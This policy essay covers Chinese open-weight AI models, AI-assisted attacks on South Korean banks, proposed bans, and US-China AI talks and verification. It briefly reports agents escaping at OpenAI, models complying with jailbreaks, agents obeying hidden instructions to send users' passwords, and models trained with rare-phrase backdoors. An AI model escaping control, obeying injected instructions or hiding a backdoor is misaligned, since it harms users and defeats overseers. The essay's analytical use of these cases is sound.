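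CAISI had found similar weaknesses in DeepSeek's older models in September 2025. With a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get around safeguards, R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to obey hostile instructions hidden in the material they were working with, such as a command to send someone the user's passwords. Strangers could use this second weakness to harm the business running the agent, whereas the harm from weak refusals falls mostly on other people.

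CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. Running a model on an American computer does not remove this bias because, as Webster points out, some of the political training is in the weights. But whoever runs the model can try to train the bias away, just as a criminal can train away refusals. The bias is a serious problem in a history tutor but matters little in a program that sorts invoices.

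CAISI is not a neutral judge of which political claims are misleading. Others can more easily check its findings on jailbreaks, and AISI later got similar results when it tested other Chinese models.

### The attacks on Korean banks

In late September and early October 2026, someone broke into at least seven South Korean financial institutions and exposed the data of at least 68,000 people. The stolen records included incomes and borrowing histories (Smalley, 2026, *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*). Officials think the attacker used ARTEX, a Chinese program that lets AI agents look for weaknesses in a network by attacking it. President Lee Jae Myung said AI had made hacking easy even for people without special skills.

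The House committee calls the attacks an early warning about open models and says a DeepSeek model powered the tool. The security company CrowdStrike found a more mixed set of tools. Lee (2026) reports in *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* that the attacker ran ARTEX with DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and American company xAI's Grok 4.6 in separate sessions of Anthropic's Claude Code. Coker (2026) reports in *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* that the attacker also used Claude.

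This is a documented case of criminals using Chinese open-weight models, but it does not show that they needed them. The main difference is that after an attack, Anthropic can close the attacker's account and look for similar behavior by other customers, while DeepSeek cannot take back a model the attacker has downloaded.

### Whether to ban Chinese models

Slashdot notes that some American government departments ban DeepSeek and other Chinese models, but private companies may use them. The House committee investigated Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor, and compared the Chinese models they use to the cheap Huawei equipment that American phone companies bought despite official warnings. Congress later funded a $5 billion program to replace that equipment. Models could be harder to remove than equipment, because a company can rename a model, alter it and build it into a product without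 telling customers where it came from.

The committee's report would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). A limited ban like this could protect a power company from hidden flaws in a Chinese model and from depending on a supplier that Beijing might cut off, but not from a criminal who uses the same model against it.

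Brookings opposes banning the models. It argues that bans weaken the incentive to innovate and invite retaliation. It compares them to American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which raised prices at home while Chinese carmakers took over markets abroad. It expects the world to adopt American open models if American developers make better ones.

This is a good case against a general ban, but the comparison with cars misses part of the problem, since a car does not handle a company's confidential records or write its software. Brookings also says there is little or no evidence for the alleged threats to national security, but it published that in August, before Zhipu's September model and the attacks in Korea. Its claim that open models are not inherently less secure is reasonable for the people who run them, who can inspect and isolate a model, but is of little use in judging the danger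 to everyone else.

### Building American open models

Jason Hsu of the Hudson Institute also thinks a ban would be a mistake. In *China’s AI Has a Winning Formula. America, Don’t Panic*, he argues that America and its allies should build open-weight models at scale and release new versions on a dependable schedule, so that businesses could build on an American model knowing a better one was coming. He sees China's talks about restricting its best models as an opportunity that will not last. The opportunity may be smaller than he hoped, because China's October draft mostly exempts open releases.

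The case for competing is partly about customers. In *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, published by the think tank CSIS, Williams (2026) argues that the United States bet on frontier models and may be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. Chinese open-weight models were seven of the ten most used on OpenRouter in August, according to a Mozilla report that Hall cites, which supports this argument. But Anthropic's sales show that many customers still pay for frontier models, so the bet has not failed.

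Funding is the main obstacle to Hsu's plan. Brookings concedes that investors have put far less into open-model companies than into OpenAI and Anthropic, but it points to Linux and Android as open systems that support profitable businesses. Google, however, can afford to give Android away because it earns money from advertising and apps. A government subsidy could solve the problem, and the House committee's report recommends a national open-weight initiative.

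*An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (Manhattan Institute, 2026) proposes a legal "safe harbor" for open weights. Safe harbors generally protect companies from some lawsuits if they meet set conditions. Strict conditions, such as independent tests before release, could encourage caution, but weak ones would remove a reason for it by reducing the risk of lawsuits.

American open models could replace Chinese ones in hospitals and banks and ease worries about political bias, but they would be no easier to recall. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) therefore calls for the United States to make *safer* open models a national priority, though it acknowledges that users can often remove the safeguards easily.

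American developers could limit the danger by releasing open models that are no better at hacking than the ones people already have. Criminals would gain little, and businesses would have an American option. A much more capable model would give criminals a better tool, and Chinese developers could build on it as they once built on Llama.

### Testing models and strengthening defenses

A company that wants to use a Chinese model can first test whether hidden instructions hijack it, whether it writes insecure code, and whether its answers change with political topics. The House report recommends that the government evaluate Chinese models systematically and that companies keep an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside each product. With such a list, a hospital could find out whether its scheduling software contains a model that has just failed a test.

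A developer could train a model to behave well until it meets a rare phrase, which ordinary tests would probably never include. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face says that safety increasingly depends on the whole system around a model, including what the system allows an agent to do. Businesses can reduce the harm from an undiscovered flaw by running a model without internet access and giving it only the files it needs, and they should do this with American models as well as Chinese ones.

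None of this stops an attacker who already has the weights. To protect themselves, potential victims have to fix their systems before open models can exploit them. AISI describes the months between a closed model and its open equivalent as time for defenders to prepare, since they can use the closed model to find their own weaknesses first.

Preparation time is useful only if people act fast enough. The Korea Times (2026) reported that KB Kookmin Bank was already building an AI-based security inspection system in July, but the bank was among those breached about two months later. *AI-powered attacks on banks expose technological lag in Korea's financial cyber defenses* (Park, 2026) describes defenses that had fallen behind across the industry. Korean regulators are now considering loosening the rules on separating banks' networks so that banks can use more AI for defense. Banks could also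 run an open-weight model inside a separated network without sending any data out.

Five months can be enough to fix a browser or a bank's login system, but it would be far too little time to prepare for a model that could help someone make a new virus, because vaccines, stockpiles and better ventilation can take years. For such a model, keeping the weights private matters much more than a head start. American law could require American developers to keep them private, but only Beijing can require that of Chinese developers.

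## Whether the two governments can restrain themselves together

The race argument assumes that if the United States is careful, China will not be. The argument is much weaker if both governments can be careful at once, because a delay by both leaves the American lead about the same.

### Two games

An agreement's chances depend on what each government would do if it knew that the other was keeping its word. In a prisoner's dilemma, each would most like to race while the other holds back. In a trust dilemma, each would most like both to hold back. Here is how a government would rank the outcomes in each game, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst):

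| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| It races alone | 4 | 3 |
| Both hold back | 3 | 4 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| It holds back alone | 1 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the United States does better by racing even if it has proof that China is holding back. An agreement lasts only if cheating is punished, for example by the other side going back to racing. If the numbers are monthly payoffs, a cheater gains 1 a month until the other side notices, and then loses 1 a month because both are racing. If noticing takes three months, cheating leaves the cheater worse off when the agreement would otherwise have lasted more than six months from the start of the cheating. But the threat of a renewed race won't deter cheating if three months is enough to win a decisive strategic advantage.

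In the trust dilemma, holding back is a government's best choice as long as it believes the other will probably hold back too. With these numbers, talks that raised an official's estimate of that chance from 40% to 60% would change the best choice from racing to holding back.

A government's behavior can show how it ranks the outcomes. If it prefers joint restraint, it gains by proving that it is holding back, so it has a reason to let the other side inspect its data centers. If it would rather race alone, it will want promises that nobody can check, or checks on its rival only. The two governments may rank the outcomes differently. If one prefers to race alone and the other knows it, both will race.

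### The talks of 2026

- **May:** Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).
- **September 21:** China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported "candid, in-depth and constructive" exchanges during trade talks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security, according to Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) had described the planned meeting as the first AI dialogue under the Trump administration. Biden's officials held one in Geneva in 2024.
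- **September 23–25:** Xi visited Washington. The two governments agreed to continue the dialogue in November and to set up a channel for AI incidents, but not to limit what either country may build.
- **November 10:** Bessent said the dialogue would include sharing methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).
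- **November 19:** Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen, three days after Washington tightened its chip controls. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, expects them to meet again in Miami in December.

### Two accounts of the same summit

The American and Chinese accounts of the September summit agree on the dialogue and the channel. According to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), the White House added that both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI of every kind. The list of eight outcomes in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) uses only "AI". Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026) reports that, in China's account of the talks, Xi said the two sides can jointly prevent the misuse and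 abuse of AI.

Trump and Xi themselves differed more. On the morning of September 24 Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" he added, meaning the Justice Department. Hours later Xi, standing beside him, said the two countries could and should keep AI "always under human control". The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) took this as some openness to setting boundaries. They differed again in Shenzhen, where Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

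Trump's statements fit the prisoner's dilemma, since he says that America is far ahead and still won't slow down, but they would also make sense if he thinks the danger is small. Xi's statements fit the trust dilemma, but a country that is behind gives up less by calling for restraint, and Roytburg lists looser American chip controls among Xi's main requests for the visit. None of the eight outcomes involves inspections. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that the value they place on AI for competition makes it very difficult for them to "take aggressive action together".

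Each side has also described the talks as a sign of its own strength. Bessent said in May that there would probably be no such discussions if China were leading, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. Chinese commentators quoted in Asia Times thought Washington wanted to talk because it feared China was getting ahead.

The incident channel is still mostly a plan. A week before the Shenzhen meeting ended, Bessent was describing it in general terms, and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. The channel also depends on the companies, because no government can give warning of an incident that the developer has missed. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice that its agents had escaped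 in July.

The most specific result came from Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This could prevent some terrible accidents. But he did not say what counts as "major", or whether an officer who approves an AI's target list in ten seconds is "involved", and neither side can see inside the other's command posts to check compliance. The promise doesn't slow AI development, which may be why the leaders were able to agree on it.

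### Safety in parallel

In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) doubts that the two countries can make binding agreements "with real teeth" now. He proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country makes its own AI safer for its own security, whatever the other does. They would also warn each other about new threats and share some of what they learn.

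Americans know more about testing whether a model can design a new pathogen or evade human control. Chinese officials have spent four years registering and testing models under detailed national rules, and Sheehan thinks those rules did not dramatically slow innovation. He would not copy the rules on speech, but he thinks Americans could learn from how the system works.

Some safety research also makes models more capable, and a test for a dangerous ability can be a first step towards building it. Sheehan would share a technique even with an adversary if it made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable. If sharing techniques seemed too risky, officials could discuss their general approach to testing without the technical details.

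He doesn't expect either side to trust the other's promises. When Chinese officials say they take a danger seriously, Americans can ask what they test for and what they do when a model fails, and the answers will show whether anyone has thought about it. Officials who know nothing about the other country's precautions are likely to assume there are none.

That kind of knowledge could be enough to change what both governments do in a trust dilemma, but it would change little in a prisoner's dilemma, because each country would take only the precautions it would have taken alone. Those might include guarding a model against theft, but not a six-month pause. Sheehan accepts that his approach may not be enough. He also rules out the most obvious bargain, trading American chips for Chinese safety measures, because he thinks a government that made its AI safer only as a concession would do it half-heartedly.

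### What a binding agreement would have to check

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Barnett and Scher call for much more than this. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that thinks superintelligence would probably cause human extinction if developers built it soon. They propose an "Off Switch", meaning the laws, institutions and technology that would let governments stop dangerous AI development everywhere. They also call for an eventual halt that might last decades.

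Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, would accept a more limited deal, and expect the two countries to verify it by tracking the use of compute. Chips are easier to track than ideas because very few companies can make the best ones. Inspectors would have three things to check:

| What to check | Possible methods | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Factory records; chips that report their location | Smuggled chips; secret production; older chips |
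| Data centers | Satellite images; electricity use; visits | Small sites; ordinary sites that switch to secret work |
| Training runs | Records of what the chips did; repeating part of the calculation | Runs on chips that nobody declared |

A chip can prove roughly where it is by answering a coded message, because no signal travels faster than light. If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,500 kilometers away and can't be in mainland China. But this works only if the owner can't copy the chip's secret key to another machine. Factory records also have gaps. If SemiAnalysis's estimate of smuggling is right, American sales records list roughly a million chips in the wrong country.

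To check a training run, inspectors could have the developer save the model's weights at regular intervals, along with the data used in between. They would then pick an interval at random, repeat that part of the training and see whether they got almost the same weights. Both governments would need to trust the computer that did this, since neither would hand its best model to the other's inspectors. Reinforcement learning makes training harder to check, because the model spends much of it producing answers, which looks from outside like serving customers.

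The largest training runs are hard to hide. Epoch AI roughly estimates that training Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ calculations. A cluster of 100,000 H100 chips running at 40% of their top speed would take almost five months to do that and would draw 100 to 200 megawatts. But Kimi K2 Thinking nearly matched Grok 4 with less than a hundredth of the compute. A thousand H100s could train such a model in the same five months. They would draw one or two megawatts and fit in a warehouse.

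Inspectors could probably enforce a limit on the biggest training runs, but not a ban on training models that match today's best. The governments would also have to keep lowering the limit. If the computing power needed to train a model to a given standard keeps halving every eight months, a run that needs 100,000 chips today will need about 12,500 in two years.

Barnett and Scher list about 400 open research questions, including how governments could monitor even the compute they know about. Brundage and Werner point to a Cold War precedent, the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. The experiment helped bring a treaty limiting the size of underground tests into force in 1990, but that was 16 years after the two governments signed it, whereas AI developers release new models every few months.

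### Cheating, broken promises and lost time

People who distrust such agreements can point to worse precedents. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections, and then secretly built the largest germ weapons program in history. In 2015 Xi and President Obama agreed that neither government would hack companies to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. Three years later American officials accused China of breaking the agreement, and China denied it. China has its own reasons to distrust American commitments. Trump abandoned the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018, although international inspectors had found Iran was complying.

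A government can also use talks to gain time. If both countries agreed to pause for three months and China secretly carried on, the United States would lose up to three months of its lead. It would still be ahead if it had started with an eight-month lead, but could fall behind if it had started with a six-week one. Requiring the agreement to be renewed every month would limit the loss, if inspectors could detect cheating that quickly.

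Washington may have delayed restrictions on the Singapore company Megaspeed to avoid a dispute with Beijing, and the wish to keep talks going could delay other measures too. But the talks did not stop Washington from tightening its chip controls just before the Shenzhen meeting.

### Where little trust is needed

Both governments have their own reasons to keep dangerous tools from criminals, just as even a government with a secret germ weapons program does not want terrorists to have such weapons. In May Bessent proposed a protocol to "make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models", according to *Bessent* (2026), a news item on a finance blog. If China kept a powerful hacking model away from gangs, Chinese banks would be safer too, so China would gain little by cheating on such a protocol.

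Restraint by one country alone would not be enough. Whoever attacked the South Korean banks this autumn used both Chinese and American models, and could have managed with whichever was easier to get. Brundage and Werner add that as the two countries advance AI, others can more easily copy what they have built.

Even on criminal misuse of AI, the two governments' interests don't match completely. Chinese companies win customers by publishing weights, and China's draft export controls would license most open releases automatically. An agreement on criminal misuse would therefore work best if it named a few abilities, such as helping to make a virus, that no developer in either country may release in an open model. Since anyone can download open models, each government could test the other country's models itself instead of relying on assurances.

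Speaking to the UN Security Council on September 23, Dario Amodei suggested a similar order: first a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then ways for governments to verify one another's commitments, then a global alert system. The ban would let both countries be more careful about what they release without either giving up any lead it has. It would not slow the training of more powerful models, so the race argument against a long pause would still apply.
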